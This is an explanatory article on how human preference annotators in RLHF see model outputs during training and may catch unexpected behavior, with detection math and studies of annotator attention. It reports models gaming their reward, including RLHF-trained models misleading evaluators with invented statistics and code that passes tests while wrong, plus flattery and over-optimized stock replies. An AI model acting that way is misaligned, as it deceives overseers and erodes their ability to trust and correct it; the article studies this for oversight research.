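# Human Preference Annotators as an Accidental Early Warning of Unexpected Model Behavior

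## How preference annotation puts people in front of raw model outputs

Preference annotation is paid work in which a person reads two or more answers from an AI model and records which one is better. Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, buy tens of thousands of these judgments and train their models on them. Developers call the people who do this work annotators, labelers, raters, tutors or crowdworkers.

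Preference annotation exists to produce training data, but it also has people reading a model's outputs while the developer is still training it. Annotators occasionally find things nobody asked them to look for, such as a disturbing passage, an odd habit of phrasing, or an answer that games the scoring rules. If word reaches someone who can act on it, the developer gets an accidental early warning. There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. Developers have also handed part of the judging to other models, and annotators don't read the outputs those models judge.

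Training a language model has two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of documents. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes the result as a document generator. Post-training, the stage that involves annotators, turns that generator into an assistant that holds a conversation and behaves roughly as people want.

### One labeling task

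*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the annotation task at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The annotator writes a message, called the prompt, in a chat window. It can be a question, a request to edit a document or any other task that can be done in text. The annotator then sees two responses, which may come from the same model or from two different ones, and picks the more helpful and honest one. The conversation continues from there, and each new message gets two more responses. A typical conversation yields about four comparisons.

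Very little of this is kept as data. The annotator also marks how strong the preference is, on a scale that Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives as eight points, with room for notes or a general rating of the conversation. The Anthropic team discarded the weakest preferences and treated all the others alike, as preference labels recording only that one answer was preferred to another.

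In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. These annotators mostly judged answers to prompts that OpenAI's customers had typed. They gave each output a quality score from 1 to 7 and answered fixed yes/no questions about it, such as whether it contained sexual content or gave harmful advice. Then they ranked all the outputs for that prompt from best to worst. The annotation page reproduced in the paper has a Submit button and a Skip button, both of which lead to the next item. OpenAI told annotators to skip a prompt when the task was very unclear.

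### From labels to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these choices to change the model. In the OpenAI project, it had three steps.

Annotators first wrote model answers for about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. For the second step they ranked between four and nine outputs on each of some 33,000 prompts. Four outputs give six pairs to compare and nine give 36, so the number of comparisons ran far above the number of prompts. On these pairs the team trained a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The difference between two such numbers stands for the chance that an annotator would prefer the first answer:

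P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two responses have equal scores, the annotator is equally likely to prefer either one. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73 percent chance of being preferred, and a three-point lead gives it a 95 percent chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the probabilities it assigns to the annotators' actual choices as high as possible.

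The third step trains the policy, which is the name for the model whose behavior the developer wants to change. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization makes high-scoring answers more likely in future. A penalty grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, to stop it from chasing the score into strange territory:

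reward = r(answer) − β · log(probability under the new policy / probability under the starting model)

Each answer at this stage is a training sample. Ouyang and colleagues ran 256,000 such episodes over about 31,000 customer prompts, and the dataset for this stage had no human labels.

So even in RLHF, people are absent for the longest part of the process. A reward model trained on the annotators' earlier choices does the scoring, and a scoring error can be repeated many times, as OpenAI researchers found in 2019 when a coding mistake reversed the sign of the reward. Annotators return when the developer repeats the second and third steps with outputs from the latest policy. Bai, Jones and colleagues did this roughly once a week during the last phase of their project, so their annotators kept seeing outputs from new versions of the model.

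### Replacing the person at the labeling step

AI feedback keeps most of this process but has a model, instead of a person, label the outputs. In the best-known version, constitutional AI, the model judges outputs against a short list of written principles called the constitution. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues introduced it at Anthropic in *Constitutional AI* (2022).

Their method starts with a supervised phase. The researchers take a model already trained to be helpful, with annotators' help, and give it a prompt meant to draw out something harmful. Its first answer is often bad. They then have the model criticize that answer using one principle and rewrite it. After several rounds, they train a fresh model on the rewritten answers.

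The second phase copies RLHF with one substitution:

1. The model from the first phase produces two answers to a harmful prompt.
2. A separate feedback model receives the conversation, both answers under the letters A and B, and one of 16 principles at random. One principle asks for the less harmful response, the one that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give.
3. The researchers read off how probable the feedback model makes each letter. If A gets 80 percent, the label is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B.
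4. A reward model learns from these labels, and the policy learns from the reward model, as before.

In one variant, the feedback model first wrote out its reasoning, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues valued because it made the decisions easier to inspect. But the pipeline did not require anyone to read that reasoning, and they conceded that automating supervision further could obscure how decisions are made.

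The change applied only to harmlessness. The reward model was trained on 182,831 comparisons from the feedback model and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons from people, so people supplied about 43 percent of the total. People had also written 42,496 of the prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and crowdworkers evaluated the results in more than 18,000 comparisons between versions of the models. People therefore still read many of the system's outputs, even though it is known for doing without human labels.

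### The label and the incidental report

The developer pays for the label. According to Lambert, the developer usually signs a contract with a vendor, a company that recruits and manages annotators, and the two agree on long written instructions. Data then arrives in weekly batches. A smaller contract of around $500,000 might run for six weeks, and the developer needs its training software ready beforehand because data that can't be used immediately tends to go stale.

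Those batches have no place for an incidental report, which is a message from an annotator about something the task did not cover. If both answers contain the same bizarre sentence and A is otherwise better written, the annotator correctly chooses A, but the label does not record the bizarre sentence. Lambert points out that the winning answer only has to be better than the alternatives, and that sometimes all the answers are wrong.

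Bai, Jones and colleagues mention one small incidental report in a footnote. They had invited their regular annotators to a channel on Slack, a workplace chat service, and also emailed them, partly so that the workers could raise problems. Some of the models generated several candidate answers, most often 16, and displayed the ones that an earlier reward model scored highest. Annotators told the team that these models were slower, and Anthropic raised the pay to compensate.

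For that to happen, the slow responses had to appear on somebody's screen, the person had to notice them, the person had to report them, and somebody at Anthropic had to act. A warning about what a model writes depends on the same four steps, and any of them can fail. The revealing output may never appear on anyone's screen, or a hurried reader may take it for ordinary clumsiness. A worker who does see that something is off may have no one to write to, or may simply press Skip. The report may also reach a developer that has a launch date to meet and doesn't want to hear about a problem.

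An oddity leads to action only if all four links hold, so their probabilities multiply. As an illustration, if each link held half the time, one oddity in sixteen would lead to action. Repetition changes these odds considerably, because a behavior that appears in thousands of answers gives the first three links many chances to hold, while a rare failure may give them only one.

The footnote is encouraging but limited evidence about the third link. Many of the workers were paid by the task, so slow models cost them money, which gave them a reason to speak up that a strange paragraph would not. OpenAI had comparable channels in the same period. Ouyang and colleagues answered annotators' questions in a shared chat room, and *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) describes hourly contractors with whom the researchers discussed tasks and gathered feedback over Slack. These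 were small groups in direct contact with the people who built the model. The arrangement is different when a vendor with a large workforce stands between the annotators and the developers.

### Other people who read model outputs

Annotators are easy to confuse with several other groups, and evidence about one group does not carry over automatically to the next.

Red teamers try to provoke failures. At Anthropic in 2022, they differed from other annotators more in their task than in who they were. In helpfulness mode, a crowdworker asked the model for help and chose the better answer, while in red-team mode, a crowdworker baited the model and chose the more harmful one. Bai, Jones and colleagues warned red teamers that they might meet upsetting content and often invited them to switch to helpfulness mode. A red teamer who gets a vile answer has succeeded, and the task has a place to record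 it. The same answer would surprise an annotator who had asked for help with a cover letter, and incidental reports describe surprises of this kind.

In-house testers are staff who try out a model before release. They know the product and can speak directly to the people responsible, which shortens the third link. The fourth link can still fail. Some of OpenAI's testers felt that the GPT-4o update of April 2025 was slightly off, but the company released it anyway and later withdrew it because it flattered users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety document released with the model, puts informal reports from pilot use under a separate heading from the automated monitoring of the same period.

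Content moderators review what people post on a platform and decide whether it may stay up. Like preference annotators, they read a lot of disturbing material, but their job is not to shape a model's training.

Users see a model's outputs only after release, but there are far more of them than annotators. Many products let users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer, and developers may use these ratings for training or to compare models. The ratings can be misleading. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied feedback from Claude.ai users and found above-average thumbs-up rates for conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Annotators who work from instructions have their own biases, but the model isn't flattering them about their own lives.

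### The warning in the constitutional AI paper

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues raised the worry that fewer labels means fewer observers in the paper that introduced constitutional AI. In section 6.2, on broader impacts, they write that their method makes it easier to train and deploy systems that "have not been thoroughly tested and *observed* by humans" (italics theirs), and that developers could end up deploying models with failures nobody foresaw. They also see a benefit, since the method may remove the need for many people to do the "rather unsavory work" of tricking models into producing harmful content.

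The relief goes to red teamers, whose conversations were the source of Anthropic's human harmlessness labels. The annotators most likely to come across something unexpected were those asking for ordinary help, and they still took part in the 2022 experiment. The warning therefore applies more strongly to removing human feedback from helpfulness training, which the team expected to be possible but left to future work.

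The researchers raised the warning as a consideration and did not measure how many failures annotators would have caught. Their results include a mild example of such a failure. When training went on too long, the policy began to answer most hostile prompts with stock comfort, telling people who had asked about racial superiority or terrorism that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers read this as over-optimization against the reward, so the scores alone would have been a poor way to detect the problem, though anyone who read a dozen answers in a row could have spotted it.

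*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) describes AI feedback as more scalable, easier to collect and significantly cheaper than human feedback, but allows that some human judgments may still matter for alignment with human values. Lambert reports that many teams new to the field skip human data and use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model. Practice varies among the large developers. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, published in June 2026, most providers still depend heavily on RLHF, and one major provider uses constitutional AI. Sharma and three colleagues (two of the four are at Anthropic) wrote in January 2026 that post-training now often includes synthetic data from written specifications or constitutions, but that human feedback "continues to play a central role".

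Lambert states that the balance of human and AI preference data behind the latest models is unknown, at least outside the companies. Anthropic's (2026) summary of Claude Haiku 5.5, released this October, mentions extensive post-training toward the values in its constitution and lists synthetic data and user feedback among the ingredients, but doesn't give proportions. But Anthropic still engages crowd workers, through outside data platforms, for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", according to the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.

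## Which outputs people read, and at what point in training

Annotators never read most of the outputs used to train a model, even when people supplied every preference label. Researchers developed RLHF partly to avoid paying people to judge every output. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs by asking contractors which of two short video clips showed better behavior. A program may need thousands of hours of play to master an Atari game, far more than the team could pay people to watch, so they trained a reward model on a few thousand comparisons and used it to score everything else.

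An Atari run lasted 50 million timesteps and used 5,500 human comparisons of pairs of 25-timestep clips, so the contractors saw at most 0.55 percent of the play. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and that the computing cost about $25. At that labeling rate, paying people to watch an entire run would have cost around $7,200.

OpenAI researchers then applied the method to language. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019). Annotators picked the best of four outputs, and a run of two million episodes used at most 60,000 of these labels. Five percent of the questions went to five different annotators, so 60,000 labels covered roughly 50,000 sets of four, or 200,000 outputs. Even if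 all of those had come from the training run, people would have read only a tenth of the run's outputs. On the story task, 5,000 labels worked about as well as 20,000, so the team had little reason to pay for more.

Some outputs could not reach an annotator. The team showed people only summaries with a line break within a certain range of lengths, and cut the text off at the break. During training, summaries without that break automatically got a fixed low score.

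### Outputs read and outputs trained on

Later projects collected so many labels that the totals can be misleading. In the 2022 OpenAI project that produced InstructGPT, the outputs annotators ranked were different from those the model produced in its 256,000 training episodes, though the numbers were similar, with between 133,000 and 299,000 outputs ranked. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, most of the comparisons used outputs from models that had only learned to imitate people's answers, and only some used outputs from models that had been through reinforcement learning.

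Annotators for Meta judged even more. *Llama 2* (2023) lists 1,418,091 comparisons, or about 2.8 million responses. Each run of proximal policy optimization had 200 to 400 iterations of 512 samples, so people judged almost 14 times as many responses as the longest run contained (about 205,000). But those responses came from many versions of the model, and the earlier versions were trained with a different procedure, rejection sampling. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best one, and training continued on the chosen answers, so no annotator had to read the rejected ones.

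Meta also used 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets, more than a million of them from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. These helped train the reward model, but labeling them had not shown anyone what Llama 2 was writing.

In Anthropic's 2022 project, which gives the clearest breakdown, Bai and colleagues collected about 162,000 comparisons, but only 22,000 (14 percent) came from the part that used models trained with reinforcement learning. All 22,000 were about helpfulness, and the red-team comparisons in the training data came from earlier models. The policy was trained on 137,000 prompts from the annotators' conversations and 369,000 written by another language model.

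All these counts are from projects published between 2017 and 2023, and current training runs may differ a great deal in scale.

### Offline, online and batched collection

A developer can collect labels before reinforcement learning, during it, or between rounds. The timing determines which version of the model annotators see and how long a new behavior can continue before anyone could see it.

In offline collection, annotators judge only outputs from the starting model. They finish before reinforcement learning begins, so they can't see anything the policy learns from it. A new behavior can go unseen until someone tries the finished model. Ziegler and colleagues had no trouble with offline collection on the story task, but their offline summarizer often wrote inaccurate summaries.

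When Christiano and colleagues used only comparisons from the start of training, the policy in Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. A program using the game's true score supplied the labels, so annotator error did not cause this. The reward model had learned from early play and was now scoring a kind of play that was not in its training data. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes the same problem in language models, where a reward model trained on the starting model's mostly mediocre outputs becomes unreliable at higher scores. Labeling new outputs helps, but it is slow and expensive.

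In online collection, annotators judge outputs from the current policy while it trains. Ziegler and colleagues set the number of labels they needed before episode n with a formula:

labels(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) · (1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²)

N₀ is the number of labels collected before training and N is the final total. If the annotators fell behind, training paused until they caught up.

Most of the labels come early, so people supervise the later stages of training less closely. The team collects 75 percent of the labels after N₀ by halfway through training and 99 percent by nine-tenths of the way through. In a run with 60,000 labels, the schedule leaves at most 600 for the last 200,000 episodes, although the team also collected some comparisons at a steady rate to check progress. Christiano and colleagues similarly reduced their labeling rate over time, aiming for about one-eleventh of the starting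 rate by the end of an Atari run.

Ziegler and colleagues also kept a queue of at least 1,000 requests waiting with the annotators. Midway through a 60,000-label run, training needed 1,000 new labels only every 33,000 episodes or more, so the policy could train for that many episodes before anyone had to judge a given output.

The online system was hard to build and debug, and the team struggled to keep label quality high, often discovering a decline only after the run was over. They recommended batched collection instead, in which the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains and annotators label new outputs between rounds. Anthropic's and Meta's weekly rounds roughly fit this description. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats them as a hybrid of offline and online learning. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta was still refreshing its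 models weekly, at least those that handle images. For those models, annotators compared outputs from a pool of the best recent versions.

When annotation is done in batches, annotators see the policy only after a round of training ends. A new behavior can spread throughout the round before they see it. Each iteration on Meta's largest model took about 330 seconds, so a full run of 200 to 400 iterations took 18 to 37 hours. A behavior could appear in the first hour and be in most answers by the next day, possibly days before annotators saw the new version.

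Anthropic's annotators had a somewhat wider view because the team showed them several snapshots from different points in training at once. The team did this to get more varied data and to compare the models. Developers generally collect fresh labels to keep the reward model accurate, and people see what the new policy does as a side effect. Meta's researchers warned that the reward model's accuracy can drop quickly without samples from the latest policy. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) explains the benefit of fresh data in much the same way.

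Examining each new version can still reveal problems. Meta's team found through qualitative analysis that their third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming lines. In response, they added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data.

### The chance that somebody reports a rare behavior

The number of outputs people read matters most when a behavior is rare. Suppose the behavior appears in a fraction p of outputs, and a person who has such an output on the screen notices and reports it with probability q. One output then leads to a report with probability pq, and fails to with probability 1 − pq. If people read N outputs, the chance of at least one report is:

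P = 1 − (1 − pq)^N

As an invented example, take a model that ends one answer in 10,000 with an insult, so that p = 1/10,000. The chance of at least one report depends on how much people read and how alert they are:

| Outputs read (N) | q = 5% | q = 50% | q = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 5% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 39% | 59% |
| 100,000 | 39% | 99% | over 99.9% |

A careful audit of 1,000 answers, in which each insult has a 90 percent chance (q) of leading to a report, finds the insult only about 9 percent of the time. This is mainly because there is a 90 percent chance that none of the 1,000 answers contains an insult. A workforce that reads 100,000 answers will see about ten insults, so even if each one has only a 5 percent chance of leading to a report, the developer hears about the problem 39 percent of the time. At that reporting rate, people would have to read about 600,000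 answers to raise the chance to 95 percent.

When p and q are small, the result depends almost entirely on the product pqN, so reading ten times as many outputs makes up for readers who are ten times less likely to report. This is the best argument for annotators as an early warning. They may be poor inspectors, partly because they may not read each output in full, but they see far more outputs than an audit covers.

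N should include only outputs from model versions that have the behavior, which can shrink it a lot. The 22,000 comparisons in Anthropic's last batch of data contain at most 44,000 responses. With q at 5 percent, the chance that somebody reports the insult is about 20 percent. If only the final week's model had the behavior, and it wrote a fifth of the responses, the chance drops to about 4 percent.

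### Prompts that annotators never see

The formula treats every output as an independent draw with the same chance of showing the behavior, but real failures often depend on the prompt. Suppose the model insults the user in 1 percent of its answers about one medical condition, and 1 percent of users' prompts are about that condition. Across all users, the rate is again one in 10,000. But if no annotator asks about the condition, the chance of a report is zero however many answers people read, while the formula gives 99 percent for N = 100,000 and q = 50 percent.

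The early projects had gaps of this kind. OpenAI took its customer prompts from the Playground, a web page where customers tried out its models, and left out prompts from customers' working products. About 96 percent of the data was in English. At Anthropic, the annotators mostly chose their own topics, and when the team first looked, roughly 20 people had produced about 80 percent of the data. A hundred thousand outputs from a small group with settled habits are much less varied than one would expect from the total.

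Bai and colleagues found a related mismatch. Their reward model, scoring answers to a fixed set of test prompts, predicted that annotators would like the newest policies much more than they did. A large part of the gap arose because the annotators' conversations differed from the test prompts. The researchers were measuring quality, not looking for strange behavior, but the same difference in prompts could hide a behavior that depends on the prompt.

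The problem may grow as more people use the models. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that prompts are becoming more diverse and may cover topics annotators don't know, and proposes collecting preference labels from users instead. These labels would cover the topics users care about, but would be collected only after users already had the model.

Developers also choose which outputs to show, and that choice can hide a behavior even when the prompts elicit it. Christiano and colleagues generated ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and showed contractors the pairs on which three reward models disagreed most. Contractors would rarely have seen an exploit that all three models scored as good play. Anthropic showed annotators only the highest-scoring answers from its rejection-sampling models. This selection exposes high-scoring exploits but hides odd answers that score badly. Users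 may still see those answers if the released model gives its first answer instead of its highest-scoring one.

Annotators' judgments are not independent, so adding more annotators doesn't help when they all have the same reason to let a behavior pass. Ziegler and colleagues' summarizer ended up copying whole sentences from news articles 98 percent of the time. Annotators saw this constantly, but the team failed to detect the problem during training. The instructions told annotators to penalize inaccuracy, not copying, and the researchers suspected that some annotators used copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate.

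### Forecasting rare behaviors from a small sample

Testing before release has the same shortage of outputs. A test set typically has hundreds or thousands of prompts, while users send billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to estimate from the small sample what will happen at the larger scale.

An ordinary test takes one answer per prompt and records whether it shows the behavior. Jones and colleagues instead estimated each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a fresh answer to that prompt would show it. This captures risk in prompts that look safe. If a prompt produces a dangerous answer once in 500 tries, a single try will almost certainly miss it. For n prompts with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance that at least one answer shows the behavior is:

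1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This is the earlier detection formula with a perfect reader (q = 1), except that each prompt has its own probability. Much of the total often comes from a few very risky prompts, so the researchers tried to forecast those. They defined Q(n) as the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. In their model, −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. They fitted this pattern to the ten riskiest prompts in the sample and extended it to larger values of n.

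For example, suppose the riskiest one in 100 prompts has an elicitation probability, Q, of at least 0.01 percent, and the riskiest one in 1,000 has at least 0.1 percent. Then −log Q has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by a quarter with each of the next two tenfold increases in the number of prompts, it reaches about 3.9, so among 100,000 prompts the developer should expect one that produces the behavior about 2 percent of the time.

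The researchers tried this on four Claude models, with prompts that asked how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how risky the riskiest prompt would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. It was too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method. But the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some misses were very large.

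The method assumes that test prompts and users' prompts come from the same distribution, so it can't reveal a failure on a kind of prompt that is missing from the sample. Developers also have to choose a behavior to look for beforehand. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword. An annotator who comes across an unexpected behavior could give developers one to look for. After a single report of an insult, a developer could measure how likely other prompts are to produce one and estimate how often users would see one.

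## What annotators notice and what gets past them

The detection formula needs a value for q, the chance that an annotator with an oddity on the screen notices and reports it. No experiment has measured q directly for paid annotators, but research on reading, attention and error-finding suggests what raises and lowers the chance that they notice.

### How much of an answer people read

Annotators can leave part of an output unread. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded which words people looked at while comparing two answers. They believe it is the first study of annotators' reading behavior. They recruited 300 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and paid each person $3 to complete a tutorial and compare ten pairs of answers. Three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs, which came from the helpfulness data that Anthropic's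 crowdworkers had labeled in 2022.

The page blurred all the text except a small area around the mouse cursor, so participants had to move the cursor over a word to read it. A word counted as covered if the cursor stayed on it for at least 160 milliseconds. On average, participants covered 55 percent of the words in the responses and 59 percent of the words in the prompts.

These figures sound worse than they are. The researchers expected coverage well below 100 percent, because readers barely pause on words like "a" and "the", or on a label like "Assistant:", even when they take in the whole sentence. A participant could also reasonably decide early if one answer rambled.

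The position of the skipped words matters more for an early warning. Participants rarely skipped words at the start of a response but skipped more toward the end, especially in the response they rejected. They skipped an average of 21.7 words in the rejected response and 15.6 in the chosen one. (These counts are too small to match 55 percent coverage, so they probably leave out words that the cursor crossed quickly.) An insult at the end of the worse response would therefore be in the part that people read least.

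Skimming didn't seem to affect the labels. Pairs of annotators who agreed had covered 58 percent of the words, and pairs who disagreed 57 percent, which is not a significant difference. A developer who judges annotators by how often they agree would therefore have little reason to discourage skimming. But an annotator can correctly pick the better answer from the first half of each and miss something strange in the second half. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later parts of the responses, which would give annotators a reason to finish reading.

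Even an annotator who notices something odd in an answer may choose it. One prompt in the PreferRead dataset asked for flavorings to mix into beef patties. One response was a question about whether the user wanted something like a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The other mentioned mayonnaise and mustard, and then included the claim that the most interesting thing about mayonnaise is that "it's used as a weapon". One annotator's cursor lingered on this phrase, so they very likely noticed it, but they still chose that response as more helpful. An ordinary annotation page would have recorded the choice but not the cursor movement.

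Professional annotators who judge much longer answers all day, and earn more by working faster, may well skip more than the participants did. The instructions told participants to read both responses carefully, and some complained that the blurring slowed them down. The researchers also left out the longest tenth of the items, so a prompt and its two responses averaged only 356 words.

### Looking without noticing

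People can also look straight at something and not notice it because their attention is on another task, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In one experiment, researchers from Harvard's Visual Attention Lab asked 24 experienced radiologists to search five CT scans for lung nodules, which are small growths that can be a sign of cancer. In the last scan, the researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla that was 48 times the size of the average nodule and faded in and out over five images. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, 20 of the 24 did not report seeing the gorilla. The radiologists spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it.

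The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* identified five studies of this kind in radiology. Some used medically significant unexpected objects, such as a large breast mass.

The experiment in *Don't blink* (Kates, Perche and colleagues, 2021) is a closer comparison because its participants read text, as annotators do. Ninety physicians read four radiology reports, with three minutes for each, and were asked to describe any abnormalities. One report contained an out-of-place sentence. For about half of the physicians, it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who*: "Don't blink, don't even blink, blink and you're dead." For the others, it was a sentence about the patient's pupils responding normally to light, which is ordinary medical language but does not belong in a report on a chest and abdomen scan.

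Of the physicians given the *Doctor Who* line, 75 percent marked it or commented on it, compared with only 22 percent of those given the sentence about pupils. Senior physicians did not do significantly better than residents. While preparing the experiment, the researchers had asked people to look for the inserted text, and those people found it easily. The physicians in the experiment had no such instruction, and some may have noticed the sentence without mentioning it.

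Of the 43 physicians who flagged either sentence, only one mentioned contacting the radiology department about it. Another wrote "ha, ha, ha" in the margin and drew a smiley face.

Annotators might do better or worse than these doctors. The radiologists with the gorilla were looking for one kind of target, while an annotator judges a whole answer. A bizarre sentence affects how good the answer is, so annotators should be more likely to notice it. But radiologists train to detect incidental findings, which are significant things outside the main purpose of a scan, and *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* notes that they are typically expected to report them. A preference task comes with no such training or duty. The medical experiments show that skilled people can miss something absurd in plain view, but the miss rates from those experiments can't substitute for q.

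### Disturbing content

Like the *Doctor Who* line, a threat or a sexually explicit passage in an answer about a cover letter has the wrong subject and the wrong tone. An annotator can see that something is wrong from that answer alone, without specialist knowledge or a source document. This is probably the easiest kind of oddity for annotators to spot, as long as they read far enough to reach it.

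Milder content is more like the sentence about pupils. If a user asks for advice about a quarrel with a partner, a slightly cruel remark about the partner fits the subject, and an annotator could mistake it for frankness.

Annotators may also treat disturbing content as part of the job. Ziegler and colleagues asked annotators to pick the most positive continuation of a story, and told them to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative and not to choose it. An annotator who rejected such a continuation had done everything the task required, and might not have wondered why the model was writing it.

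### Odd habits

A verbal habit is harder to notice because each instance may be harmless. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude et al., 2026) studied the phrase "rather than" in research papers about language technology. The phrase appeared 0.13 times per 1,000 words in papers from 2019 and about once per 1,000 words in papers from 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6-sol used it about twice per 1,000 words when asked to write papers from real titles and abstracts.

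Two of the researchers then read 1,000 uses of the phrase without knowing which papers they came from, and marked the ones that annoyed them. In a sample from 2026 papers, one reader marked 11.5 percent and the other 8.3 percent. But papers from 2026 contain eight uses on average, and the team estimated that about half of these papers would annoy each reader at least once. Of the 116 uses marked in this sample, both readers marked only 13.

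These readers were experienced researchers who already disliked the phrase. Annotators who compared single responses seem to have liked it. In two public datasets of human preference labels, a response that contained "rather than" had higher odds of winning than a response of the same length without it, by 37 percent in one dataset and 24 percent in the other. Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that the contrast seems careful and honest in a single response, and that its drawback appears only when it recurs across a text.

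Their evidence that preference labels caused the habit is indirect. They also tested an open model, Tülu 3, at successive stages of training, and the phrase was no more common after preference training than before it. The responses containing the phrase may also have been better in other ways.

Even a large change in such a habit is hard for annotators to notice while comparing responses. The two responses in a PreferRead item total about 270 words. If chatbot answers used "rather than" as often as the research papers did, an annotator would see it once in 27 comparisons at the 2019 rate and about once in four at the 2026 rate. Someone who does hundreds of comparisons could notice the change, but only if they remember what earlier answers were like. A colleague looking at a single example may see nothing wrong with it.

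### Factual and logical errors

Annotators can miss an error because finding it takes more knowledge or time than they have. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested contractors from the pool of paid annotators that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. Some contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and others reviewed the altered code. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult reference manuals, and took around 50 minutes per review.

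Even so, ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model OpenAI had trained to review answers, both caught substantially more of the bugs than the contractors did. The researchers attributed the gap mainly to the contractors making fewer comments. Some contractors also lacked the specialist knowledge a task required, and some bugs were hard to find. The contractors who inserted the bugs had tried to choose ones that a model would miss at least once in three attempts, so the test was not set up to favor the models. But the inserted bugs were harder for people to catch than the ones annotators had already found in ChatGPT's own answers.

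CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that had been rated "flawless". Most of the tasks with errors did not involve code.

RLHF itself can make errors harder to see. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) compared how well people judged a model's outputs before and after RLHF. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, with the model arguing for one of them. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

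Evaluators approved the trained models' outputs more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. The evaluators had become worse at rejecting wrong ones:

| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
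| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Before training, the model's errors were often easy to spot. It might start by defending one answer and end up defending the other, or cite evidence that had nothing to do with the question. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. The faulty programs it wrote before training usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, they could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests and still be wrong. Their code was also more tangled, so evaluators had to rely on tests instead of following the logic.

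The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't being lazy. When the researchers trained a model on true correctness instead, its errors misled people far less often, which suggests that the imperfect reward was the cause.

This means q can fall during training. Training reduces the mistakes people catch, because they lower the model's reward, but does much less about the ones people miss. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few outputs can be fooled in the same way.

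The experiment used small models, with about seven billion parameters, and strict time limits. The programming reward came from the two simplest tests for each problem, not directly from human labels. It used simple tests because a pilot study had found that people checked programs with them. Wen's evaluators also saw only one output at a time, whereas an annotator usually sees two and can tell that at least one is wrong if they contradict each other.

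### Answers that exploit the instructions

Annotators can notice a behavior and approve of it. This is probably what happened with Ziegler and colleagues' summarizer, which copied whole sentences 98 percent of the time for news articles and 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts.

Annotators preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's for 96 percent of the Reddit posts and 91 percent of the news articles. They also preferred them to summaries written by people, for 96 and 84 percent respectively. But a method that just copied the first three sentences of each text beat the trained model in 55 percent of comparisons on Reddit posts and 60 percent on news articles.

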